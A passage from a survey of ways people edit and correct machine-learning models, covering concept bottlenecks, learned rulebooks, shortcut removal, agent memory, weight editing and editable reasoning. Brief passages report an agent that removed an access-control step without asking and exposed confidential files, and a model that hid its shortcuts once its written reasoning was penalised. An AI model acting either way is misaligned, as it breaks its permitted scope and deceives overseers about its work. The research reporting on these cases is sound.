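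Wagner and Garcez report that their method scores better on fairness measures than existing fairness methods while maintaining classification performance, though their summary of these experiments gives no figures. The logic is also looser than the rule's wording suggests. If the program averages over people, the network satisfies the rule when both groups default equally often on average, which does not guarantee equal treatment for any particular woman and man.

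### Rules that the network learns and people can edit

In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024), the model learns a "rulebook" that people can read and change, so they don't need to know the rules in advance. In each rule, every concept must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. For example, the model learned from restaurant reviews that a review is negative if it describes neither the food, the ambience nor the noise level as good.

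For each input, a neural network called the selector assigns a probability to each rule. The prediction is

P(label) = Σ P(selector picks rule) × P(rule is true)

Suppose a knee model has two rules for severe arthritis, "spur and narrowing" and "narrowing without a spur". With spur at 0.2 and narrowing at 0.9, the first is true with probability 0.18 and the second with probability 0.72. If the selector gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the answer is 0.34. Another image with the same findings could get any answer between 0.18 and 0.72, because a selector that nobody can read sets the weights from the image.

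This freedom keeps the model accurate when its concepts are incomplete. In a test on adding digits, Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for 0 and 1. Their model was still 94.7% accurate, while four strict concept bottleneck models scored between 0% and 78%. Their model also reached 63.2% on celebrity photographs and 85.1% on the restaurant reviews, compared with 65.3% and 88.7% for a network without concepts.

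The same freedom can make the rules meaningless. Debot and colleagues prove that with three particular rules, one of which is always true, the selector could produce any answer by choosing among them. They add a training term that favours rules resembling the cases the selector applies them to, which makes this outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out.

To test rule edits, the researchers gave the digit model a rulebook too small to hold all the correct rules, so it learned some wrong ones. Halfway through training, they added correct rules by hand, such as "the sum is 8 if the digits are 3 and 5". The model learned to select these rules where they gave the right answer. In every run, adding them also caused the model's own rules to become correct. One of them turned into "the sum is 8 if the digits are 4 and 4". Unlike an expert adding rules about knees, the researchers knew the right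 rules from arithmetic.

Unlike the other methods, explicit rules also let a program prove, before anyone uses the model, that a statement about its predictions holds for every possible combination of concept values. For example, both knee rules above require narrowing, so the model cannot predict severe arthritis without it, whichever rule the selector picks. Debot and colleagues used this kind of check to prove that their celebrity model never predicts wavy hair for someone it classifies as bald. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends the method to a model that also predicts some concepts from others, so a user can check, for instance, that "black wings" always excludes "white wings".

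After editing a rule, a hospital could rerun a list of such checks. They would cover only the properties that somebody had thought to write down, and they apply to concept values, not to patients. If the network misses the narrowing on a film, the grade will be wrong even though the proof still holds.

### Removing a concept the model should not use

Enouen and Galhotra study concept bottleneck models that discover their own concepts or take them from a long list. Such models may therefore use concepts an expert would reject. Their main example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs. In the training data, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can classify most of the photographs correctly from the background.

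Deleting background concepts such as "beach" and "forest" can fail in two ways. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, or the model may have relied on the deleted ones so heavily that it has little left to base its predictions on. Ordinary retraining does not reliably help, because the background still helps predict the label in the training data. In one model, retraining after the removal introduced "water" and "bamboo" as new background concepts.

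Their method, CBDebug, turns the expert's decision about a concept into information about every training image:

1. **Label.** The model scores each image for the rejected concepts. A high score for "beach" marks a picture as probably having a beach in it, so nobody has to label backgrounds by hand.
2. **Reweight.** Each image gets a weight that makes the rejected concepts useless for predicting the label.
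3. **Augment.** The program mixes pictures of rejected concepts into images with low weights and leaves their labels unchanged. A waterbird on a lake might get some bamboo.

To see how the weights work, suppose there are images of 50 waterbirds, 45 of them on water, and 50 landbirds, 45 of them on land. Shuffling the labels at random would leave about 25 images in each of the four combinations of bird and background. A waterbird on water therefore gets the weight 25/45 ≈ 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 25/5 = 5. After weighting, each combination counts as 25 images, and the background no longer predicts the bird. CBDebug estimates these ratios with a classifier that learns to distinguish real pairs of concept scores and labels from shuffled ones.

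Six computer science graduate students chose the concepts to remove, each working with two models and two datasets. The second dataset shows cats and dogs, and its misleading clue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. One model represents roughly 100 to 200 concepts as image patches. The other, a post hoc concept bottleneck, has 10 to 30 concepts in words. The table gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land.

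| Model and data | Original | Removal only | Removal and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, birds | 92.3 / 71.9 | 92.6 / 74.4 | 92.4 / 72.5 | 93.7 / 79.4 |
| Words, birds | 63.5 / 25.8 | 61.2 / 13.9 | 66.9 / 33.2 | 73.6 / 51.9 |
| Patches, cats and dogs | 80.9 / 52.4 | 81.4 / 55.0 | 81.2 / 53.3 | 82.3 / 57.3 |
| Words, cats and dogs | 92.9 / 84.5 | 89.0 / 73.9 | 93.1 / 84.4 | 93.4 / 89.3 |

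Removal alone slightly helped the model that had many concepts and hurt the one that had few. CBDebug improved accuracy on the worst group in all four cases without lowering average accuracy. The word-based model's results varied widely, though. Its 51.9% on the birds has a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions.

Such edits can also lower average accuracy. In a further test, the language model GPT-3.5 chose the concepts, and the task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the misleading clue. CBDebug raised accuracy on the worst group from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Reweighting without augmentation did better on both measures (53.3% and 73.9%), so part of the loss came from the method and not from giving up the clue. Removal without retraining left average accuracy at 19.9%.

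The students had an easier task than an expert would have in practice. The instructions explained what a misleading clue is and told them that the researchers had added some to the word list. Even so, two students working on the same word-based model agreed on only 51% of the concepts for the birds and 45% for the cats and dogs. They agreed far more often about image patches, at 98% and 82%.

Checking the worst group is a good way to detect side effects, but it requires knowing which group each test image belongs to. The researchers knew because they chose datasets with documented biases. A hospital that has just discovered its model relies on metal markers would first have to record which test films show one. The method also treats a concept as misleading for the whole task, so an expert cannot reject it for one diagnosis and keep it for another.

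### Carrying an edit back into a black box

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, apply concept removal to networks that have no concept layer. They build a small concept model beside the network, edit it, and train the network to imitate the result:

1. Find the classes that the network most often confuses, such as two similar flowers.
2. Train a concept model to reproduce the network's predictions for those classes. Its concepts are phrases proposed by a language model.
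3. Identify the concepts that count against the right class or in favour of a wrong one, and set their weights to zero.
4. Train the original network to match the edited concept model on the confused classes and its own earlier predictions on all the others.

The last step guards against side effects. A frozen copy of the network supplies target probabilities for classes outside the edit, and training penalises the network for departing from them.

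Most of the gains in accuracy were below two points, and the largest, on CIFAR-10, was from 80.92% to 83.56%. Removing randomly chosen concepts also raised accuracy. Across the six combinations of network and dataset that include this control, the average gain was 0.72 points with the selected concepts and 0.30 with random ones. About two fifths of this average gain therefore did not depend on which concepts the program removed, and may come from the additional training.

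A program selected the concepts to remove by their contribution to errors, so nobody made the edits by hand. Thirty paid volunteers later judged some of the removed concepts and tended to agree that they were clues shared by the two classes the model had confused. This makes the selection plausible, but doesn't show whether people would have picked the same concepts unprompted.

Overall accuracy did not fall in any reported test, so the edits corrected at least as many images as they made wrong. For flowers, Xiong and colleagues also count the corrected images in each class, but they don't count the images that the network classified correctly before the edit and incorrectly afterwards. The gain in accuracy was fairly stable when the edit covered fewer than a quarter of the classes, but it shrank markedly when the edit covered all of them.

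### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues correct a network without giving it any concepts. A person marks parts of the input that should not matter, and training penalises the network for being sensitive to them. The loss has three parts:

loss = error in the answers + λ₁ × wrong reasons + λ₂ × size of the weights

The second part is

Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

Here xₙd is feature d of example n, such as one pixel of one image, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to class k. Aₙd is 1 if a person has marked the feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the predicted log probabilities would change if the feature changed slightly.

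Suppose a two-class knee model puts a weight of 3 on a metal marker at the edge of the film. For a probability p of severe arthritis, the derivative is 3 × (1 − 2p). At p = 0.9 it is −2.4, and its square is 5.76. With a weight of 0.5 the square would be only 0.16 at the same probability, so the penalty strongly pushes the weight down during training. At p = 0.5 the penalty is zero, so in a two-class model its effect comes mainly from cases where the model is confident.

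The main experiment used images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test it was random. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate in training but only 55% in the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy matched that of a network trained on normal digits, about 96%. The correction caused no measurable loss of accuracy, presumably because the digits contain all the information the network needs.

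A program that had the squares' positions made the marks. On a simpler set of coloured images, the network switched to the intended rule after about 1,000 marked examples, 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included marked examples. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty over deleting the marked features because people's marks may be imprecise and a feature can be irrelevant in one example and relevant in another.

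If λ₁, the strength of the penalty, is much too high, the network learns to reduce the penalty but not to predict the answers, so it does no better than guessing. Developers would normally tune λ₁ on held-out data, but if those data contain the same misleading clue, the worst setting may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two parts of the loss are about equally large. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

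They also propose a version for cases where nobody knows the right reasons. The program trains one network, marks the features it relied on most, trains a second network that must avoid them, and so on. An expert then chooses among several networks that are similarly accurate for different reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second network ignored the squares, though a later one used them again in some cases.

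### Feedback during learning

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes CAIPI, an interactive method for giving a model feedback on its reasons. The learner picks a case for the user to label, and shows its prediction and an explanation of it. The user can correct the prediction, the explanation or both.

The most interesting case is a right answer for a wrong reason. A radiologist might agree that a knee is severely arthritic but object that the model relied on the metal marker. CAIPI then adds counterexamples to the training data. Here, they would be copies of the film with the marker changed or blanked out and the grade left at "severe". Unlike the penalty of Ross and colleagues, this works for any model, because it changes only the data.

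According to *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (2023), CAIPI's counterexamples easily correct models misled by irrelevant features in experiments where those features are known. The paper proposes a method that lets users correct how much every feature counts, whereas CAIPI lets them mark features only as irrelevant.

A separate program produces CAIPI's explanations after the model makes its prediction. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) repeats Teso's warning that such explanations can be fragile and unfaithful. The radiologist might then correct a reason that the model did not use, while the explanation omits the real one.

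### Faults that nobody can point to

Marking part of an image works only if the misleading clue is in a separate area from the object being classified. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) gives the example of handwritten digits that each have their own colour during training. A network was 100% accurate on the training images and 23% accurate when the colours no longer matched. A heat map of the pixels it relied on highlighted the digit, which is where a person would want it to look. The user has no region to mark because the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels.

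They built a harder dataset, CLEVR-Hans, from computer-generated scenes of simple objects. In its three-class version, the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and during training the cube is always grey. The second contains a small sphere, always metal in training, and a small metal cube. The third contains a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. The test images show cubes of all colours and spheres of both materials.

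Stammer and colleagues compared an ordinary image network with a neurosymbolic one, which first lists the objects in a scene with their shape, size, colour and material, and then classifies the list. A user can inspect which entries the neurosymbolic network relied on and object directly to one, such as "grey". The experiments used only simulated feedback.

| Network and feedback | Test accuracy, three classes | Test accuracy, seven classes |
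|---|---|---|
| Image network, no feedback | 70.3 | 84.5 |
| Image network, relevant objects marked | 70.8 | 89.3 |
| Neurosymbolic, no feedback | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Neurosymbolic, true class rules as feedback | 91.3 | 95.0 |

With three classes, feedback on which properties mattered raised the neurosymbolic network's accuracy by nearly ten points, while feedback on which image regions mattered barely changed the image network's accuracy. But the neurosymbolic network had two advantages. The researchers had already trained its object detector on labelled scenes of the same kind, and its feedback consisted of the complete correct rules. Someone with those rules and a reliable list of objects could program the classifier directly.

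A more realistic test used one general instruction, that grey should never matter. It raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but raised accuracy over all three classes only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are equally large, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Stammer and colleagues call the advantage substantial for the first class and minor overall, and do not discuss the drop in the other two classes.

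The cause is uncertain. The network may have begun to treat a large cube of any colour as a sign of the first class, and scenes from the other classes can contain one too. The penalty may also have been too strong, as in the experiments by Ross and colleagues. The exact size of the loss is also uncertain, because results varied by several points between training runs.

The paper introduces its approach with a broader instruction, "never focus on the color to make your decision". That would suit its opening example, but in the three-class dataset it would remove the property that defines the third class (blue and yellow spheres). A concept-level instruction takes seconds to give and applies to every image, so even a slightly careless one does damage across the whole dataset.

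*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) classifies methods of this kind. Enouen and Galhotra place CBDebug in this line of work. CBDebug's users mark concepts once for the whole dataset, whereas the method of Ross and colleagues needed marks on individual examples.

In *Symbols and Neurons* (July 2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies that combine symbols with deep learning. They found that studies with human subjects are scarce and that evaluation practices differ widely. They recommend reporting how well a model satisfies its rules as well as how accurate it is. The typical hazards they list include conflicting prior knowledge, as when two experts add contradictory rules, and specification drift, when a rule stays in force after the practice it describes has changed.

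## Tests of editable memory and editable written reasoning in language models

Although most language models have no concept layer or rulebook to edit, people can edit two kinds of text that the models use. One is a memory, a store of facts and corrections that a program keeps outside the model's weights and adds to its input. The other is the reasoning or plan that the model writes before it answers.

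A person can edit a language model's memory or its written reasoning with just an ordinary sentence. But the model can still reach an answer without using the edited text, because it also has the question and everything it learned in training.

### How a stored correction reaches a later answer

Chat assistants usually keep their memory as short statements about the user. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT may add statements after each message, and Claude may add them at the end of a session. In the simplest set-up, the program puts the whole list into the prompt with each new question. Larger memories need a search to pick out a few entries. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most deployed agents use readable stores like these instead of writing new knowledge into the weights, because a user's birthday, for example, is hard to locate in the weights,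 methods for deleting it are immature, and every new fact requires more training.

Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022), in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, give an example from TeachMe, a question-answering system with a memory for corrections. A user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe says it can, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user objects that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe tries again and still says yes, but its new explanation includes the false belief that magnets attract copper. The user marks this as false, and the third answer is right. The correction can then affect later answers in three steps:

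1. **Storage.** The sentences "A penny is made of copper" and "A magnet cannot attract copper" go into the memory.
2. **Retrieval.** Later, someone asks whether a magnet can attract a copper pan. A keyword search compares the question with the stored sentences and returns up to five, including the one about magnets and copper.
3. **Use.** The program adds these sentences to the model's input. It also makes the model try arguments that start from each of them, asks the model whether it believes every premise, and chooses the answer with the highest-scoring argument.

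The correction can fail at any of these steps. A question about whether a compass needle would stick to a water pipe shares no important word with the stored sentence, so the search might miss it. Even if the search finds the sentence, the model can select an argument that doesn't use it.

### Three early systems

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a model's yes-or-no answers about 85 animals and plants. The model accepted nearly all true statements but also many absurd ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". A solver then compared the answers with 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Each answer and rule had a weight, and the solver looked for the set of answers that minimized the total weight of the original answers changed and the rules broken.

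Suppose the model answers with weight 0.9 that a poodle is a dog and with weight 0.6 that it has no tail, and the rule that dogs have tails has weight 0.8. Keeping both answers breaks the rule, for a penalty of 0.8. Changing the first answer has a penalty of 0.9, and changing the second has a penalty of 0.6. The solver picks the smallest penalty, so it changes the second answer to say that a poodle has a tail.

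The system also gave the model related stored answers before each new question. With both mechanisms, its F1 score, which penalises both rejecting true statements and accepting false ones, was 86.6 at the end of the test, compared with 69.3 for the model alone. But the test favoured the system, because Kassner and colleagues labelled some facts by hand and derived other labels from the same rules that the solver enforced, so answers that obeyed the rules were likely to count as correct.

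In a brief trial, a person corrected every wrong belief in the memory (six on average) after the first tenth of the questions. The final F1 and consistency scores were each two points higher, not counting the gain from the corrected beliefs themselves. The solver could also spread mistakes. For example, the model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but several weak clues, such as rats having tails and catching mice, together outweighed this answer.

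*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) stored users' clarifications of what they meant. When a user asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 gave "wood", which sounds similar. The user explained that "similar to" refers to meaning. The program saved this explanation with the question and added it to the prompt whenever a similar question came up. GPT-3's output also included its interpretation of each question, so users could spot a misunderstanding without knowing the right answer.

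Simulated users gave the feedback. On questions about words, the share that GPT-3 understood correctly rose from 37% to 98% when the system searched its memory for relevant feedback, and to 80% when it simply filled the prompt with the most recent feedback. Moral questions were harder because situations that call for the same clarification, such as filling in a false time sheet and telling one's parents that a party is a study session, may have few words in common. On the harder of two sets of moral questions, GPT-3 scored 34.4% without memory, 38.5% with a standard search method and 45.2% with a search designed for the task.

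TeachMe's gains were smaller. In the simulated test, a program supplied the key fact whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on one dataset and from 73.6% to 75.9% on another. When the same model answered directly, without building an argument, it was slightly more accurate than the starting figures. Compared with that baseline, both gains were only 1.8 points.

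Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also examined 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong. In 27, the right fact was in memory but the search did not find it, and in 12 the fact was missing. In the other 11, the model had the right fact but did not use it well. The memories held at most about 2,000 facts, and a larger memory would be harder to search.

Eight people from the researchers' own organisation then taught TeachMe by hand. The researchers chose 31 questions about five scientific facts that TeachMe struggled with, using one question per fact for teaching and the other 26 for testing. Teaching took 19 minutes on average, with 2.7 corrections or other actions per question. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 38% to 55%. This shows that real people's corrections can carry over to new questions about the same fact, but the test did not measure their effect on a wider range of questions.

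Of the 208 test answers, 41 changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. In one of the seven, a user had taught TeachMe that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate. TeachMe retrieved this fact when asked which animal breathes with gills, and changed its answer from salmon to penguins.

### Do current systems find and follow stored corrections?

Assistants now write much of their own memory, and it may differ from what the user agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Between 86% and 100% of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user.

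Users can find such errors by inspecting the memory. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) notes that commercial assistants let users view and delete entries. However, a listed entry has no effect if the search never retrieves it, and a system that removes entries that don't seem useful may delete it without ever testing whether it helps.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether systems act on a change in the user's life. In one scenario, a user says they cycle to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The researchers then ask three kinds of question. They ask directly whether the user still cycles to work, ask for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides every day", and ask for a commuting plan. The test has 400 scenarios, with conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of good answers.

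| System | Direct question | Question assumes the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem memory | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM memory | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

When a question assumed the old fact, LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems in the test, retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time. In those cases 99% of the answers were still wrong, so retrieval was not the main problem. LightMem had usually kept the old entry and ranked it first. When new information arrives, Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMEM, checks whether an old entry is still valid, so the model doesn't have to settle the conflict during a later conversation.

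These scenarios are harder than an explicit correction, because the user never says that the old fact is out of date. Some are also debatable. In one, a user finds a desert scorpion in their boot, and the system should conclude from this that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be on holiday.

The FactConsolidation test gives a system a long list of numbered facts in which later entries replace earlier ones about the same thing. The longest version has 18,332 facts, according to *MoM* (2026). On this version, the method in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) answered 93% of direct questions correctly with GPT-4o and 82% with GPT-4o-mini. On questions that required combining facts, it answered only 41% correctly with GPT-4o and 27% with GPT-4o-mini. These were the best results reported on the test by June 2026.

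The search is again part of the difficulty. Suppose the memory records that Ana now works for Orion and that Orion has moved to Lisbon. A keyword search for "In which city does Ana work?" finds the first fact because it contains her name, but not the second, which shares no keywords with the question. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) found that systems with this kind of search answered 28–37% of such questions correctly on the shortest list and 17–19% on one about five times as long. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer agent that searches again after finding the first fact might do better.

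A retrieved correction can also conflict with what the model learned in training. *Task Matters* (2025) found that all the models it tested did worse when they had to contradict their trained knowledge, except on tasks that required no knowledge. The models relied more on their trained knowledge when a passage was less plausible. This is useful when the passage is wrong, but a user's correction may look implausible because the model has learned the opposite. *MIRAGE* (2026) changed one intermediate fact in multi-step questions and found that the main failure was answering from outdated trained knowledge.

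### How widely a correction should apply

A stored correction can also affect cases the user did not have in mind. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 had a note from an earlier task in which it deleted a scratch file. It later removed an access-control step without asking, which opened confidential case files to every reader on the account. With the note in memory, the agent acted unsafely in all ten runs. In another example, a note from a request for blunt criticism led a model to mark down a mathematical proof that human graders had given full marks. The original requests were harmless, but the notes turned them into general habits. These selected examples do not show how often this happens.

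Designers therefore try to store the scope of a correction along with its content. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that discards corrections concerning only the current task, stores those for a particular situation with conditions for their use, and keeps the rest as long-term facts or preferences.

In an example from *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a model has to find people aged at least 18 in a database but writes the filter as "age > 18", which leaves out the 18-year-olds. The system stores the corrected filter, "age >= 18", with a note that it applies when the request includes the boundary value, so a later request for people strictly over 18 should not trigger it. These corrections come from an automatic checker, which can run both queries and compare the results. No such check exists for most of what users tell an assistant.

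*TellOnce* (2026) turns a user's correction to a coding agent into a lasting rule and, where possible, a check that runs alongside the agent and can block a forbidden action. With such a check, the agent can't break the rule simply by ignoring the text. TellOnce leaves a rule inactive if the user's meaning or intended scope is unclear, and removes an existing requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it.

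### Conclusions that outlast the corrected fact

Agents store conclusions as well as facts, and correcting a fact does not update the conclusions drawn from it. For instance, someone may correct the date of a knee operation in an agent's memory but leave a note that the patient is still recovering. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this with 462 questions. Accuracy was 90.7% when the fact was corrected but the old conclusion stayed in memory. It rose to 99.6% when the researchers removed the conclusion, and to 99.1% when they replaced it with an unrelated statement of the same length, which shows that the old conclusion caused the errors rather than the extra text. The longer a mistake went uncorrected, the more conclusions the agent built on it, and the less it helped to correct the fact alone.

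The opposite problem arises when a memory keeps only the conclusion. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested cases where a stored total was wrong and a user named the component that contained the error, without giving the right value. Two models recalculated the total correctly in 99% and 100% of cases when the memory still contained the source figures, but never when it contained only the total. The source figures also protected against false corrections. When the user blamed a correct component, the models checked it, found no error there and still gave the true total.

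*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that go along with a user's claim and save it. It found that correcting the stored notes worked better than taking back the claim in conversation. Under one agent system, 35.3% of follow-up tasks failed with no intervention, 30.3% after explicit edits to the notes, and 27.8% after downgrading the status of the stored claims in general. A single strong instruction before the agent wrote to memory worked as well as two rounds of editing afterwards.

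### Changing a fact in the weights

Developers can also change what a model knows by editing its weights. Methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate a small change to the weights that makes the model give a new answer to a particular question. The new fact is then stored in the model, so no search is needed. However, the edit may not produce the changes that should follow in other answers. Researchers call these changes ripple effects.

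RippleEdits, a standard test, checks an edit's effects on related facts by type. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the types with an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores for 100 separate edits to facts about well-known subjects. The table combines the examples from the first paper with the scores, in percent, from the second.

| What should happen after the edit | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
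|---|---|---|---|
| The edit holds under another name for the subject | Sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson | 13 | 100 |
| Facts about the new sibling follow | Profession of Prince's sibling | 26 | 48 |
| The edit holds for an indirect description | Sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated facts stay the same | Prince's mother | 22 | 60 |

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) divided the neighbouring facts into those that should change and those that should not. On average across typical editing methods, 62.5% of the facts that should change did so correctly. Among the facts that should not change, the edits replaced the original answer in 64.7% of cases. A stored sentence can also mislead a model, as the penguin answer showed, but a user can find and delete it.

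*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) offers an explanation for why facts added by further training are hard for a model to combine. Training on "Ana works for Orion" teaches the model to say "Orion" when asked about Ana's employer. To name her employer's city, the model has to use Orion internally as the starting point for a second step, and ordinary training does not store the fact in a form suited to that step. When the researchers wrote facts into the model in the form the second step needs, the model combined them more often than facts it already knew.

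*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead trains models on questions that combine the new fact with older ones, which substantially improved their answers to multi-step questions. Both methods require training, so they are suited to developers and a user could not apply them during a conversation.

### Changing a written step

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person can change one of these steps and have the model continue. To test whether this works, researchers replace a step and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. *LIFT* (2025) defines the effect of step i as

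effect of step i = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here q is the question, a the original answer, r the original reasoning and r⁽ⁱ⁾ the reasoning with step i replaced. Suppose a model writes that a knee has a spur and a narrowed joint and concludes that the arthritis is severe. If changing "spur" to "no spur" lowers the probability of "severe" from 0.8 to 0.2, the effect is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. If the probability stays at 0.8, the effect is zero.

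The result depends on whether the later steps are kept or regenerated. If they are kept, one of them may still mention the spur and so preserve the old information. If the model regenerates them, as *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes for agents, it may correct the edit and return to its first answer. The score would then be low even though the model had read the edited step. A high score is also ambiguous, because a nonsensical step could lower the probability of the original answer simply by confusing the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore uses edits that imply a specific new answer and checks whether the model gives it.

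Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential early test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether this changed the model's answer. The effect varied greatly between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

### Edited checklists, rubrics and traces

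Some applications have the model fill in a fixed form before it decides, partly so that experts can correct the form. A doctor might change an item on a diagnostic checklist, or a teacher an entry in a grading rubric. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested such edits on twelve models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion weights. They chose tasks in which the completed form determines the answer. For example, a chemistry grade is the sum of the points for the rubric items marked true, so each edit implies exactly one correct grade.

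The next table shows how often a model's answer matched its form before and after a program edited the form. The percentages are averages over the twelve models, calculated from the published scores.

| Task | What the program edits | Match before edit | Match after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric entries | 63 | 58 |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70 | 55 |
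| Checking statements about a table | A database query | 29 | 48 |
| Predicting what a program outputs | A step in the trace of its variables | 46 | 30 |

Somov and colleagues emphasise a different figure, the gap between the share of cases that match before the edit and the share that match both before and after. It averages 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks. This gap can be large even if edits don't affect consistency, because fewer cases will match twice than once. The match rate fell by only about five points after the edit on the grading task, and it rose on the table task. On every task, more than 40% of the answers after an edit did not follow from the edited form, which is a more basic problem for users.

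On the programming task, larger models followed edits less well. The largest model's answer matched its trace in 74% of cases before the trace was edited and 17% afterwards. It could probably work out the result from the program, with little need for the trace. On the grading task, where a model needs the rubric to calculate the score, larger models generally followed edits better.

Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which is discouraging because users will mostly want to correct errors. The two groups contain different cases, though, since a program can correct a form only where the model filled it in wrongly, and those cases may be harder.

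Stronger instructions did not reliably help. One prompt told the models to treat the form as the ultimate truth. With this prompt, the answers of one model with eight billion weights matched the form both before and after the edit in 63% of grading cases, up from 52%, but in only 21% of cases on factual claims, down from 31%. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edited form raised the share to 73% on grading but left it at 29% on factual claims, close to the original 31%. The same training raised the model's accuracy on factual claims from 63% to 92%, so a model can become much more accurate without becoming easier to correct.

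The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen 3 models, so the results do not directly apply to models that reason at length before answering. In 2025, Zidi Xiong and colleagues edited the reasoning drafts of such models and found that the models followed some kinds of step better than others and often gave answers that did not match the draft's conclusion.

### Penalising what the model writes

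Developers can also try to correct written reasoning by penalising unwanted steps during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Google did this by accident in one training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

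For a user who edits a model's reasoning, an unmentioned shortcut is worse than a stated one. If the model writes that it plans to skip a test, the user can delete that line. If it skips the test without writing so, the user has no line to edit and may conclude from the reasoning that nothing is wrong.

### Letting a program compute the answer

A stricter design does not let the model decide what follows from an edit. The model translates the problem into a formal language, a person can check and change the translation, and a solver or another program computes the answer. Suppose a guideline says to refer patients "with a spur or narrowing who are over 50". The model might write

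refer = spur or (narrowing and over 50)

A 40-year-old with a spur would then get a referral. If the radiologist knows that the age limit applies to both findings, she can move the brackets:

refer = (spur or narrowing) and over 50

The solver now returns no referral for this patient, and it will apply the edited formula in the same way to every other patient.

Somov and colleagues tested a simple version of this design. The model passed the form to a program, which added up the rubric or ran the query in the model's place. In most cases, this shrank the gap between the rate of matching before the edit and the rate of matching both before and after it to below three points. On factual claims, the gap fell from as much as 63 points to three or less for all eight models tested. The smallest models still made mistakes when copying a rubric into the program's required format. Copying a form is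 much easier than reasoning from it, so the result supports letting a program do the calculation but doesn't show that the models got better at following edited reasoning.

The remaining risk is that the translation is wrong. A solver can reject a formula with a missing bracket, but it cannot determine which of the two referral formulas matches the guideline, because both are valid. The mistaken "age > 18" is also valid, so the solver would not catch it. The person who checks the translation must therefore be able to read formulas, which is harder than reading an English sentence.

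Translation errors also affect memories that store facts in a structured form. In the *MoM* experiment, a small model converted the shortest FactConsolidation list into entries, each with a key that identifies what it is about. The list covered 239 keys, but the model created 346. A step that merges duplicates reduced this to 307. If a correction ends up under a new key, the old fact remains active under the old key.

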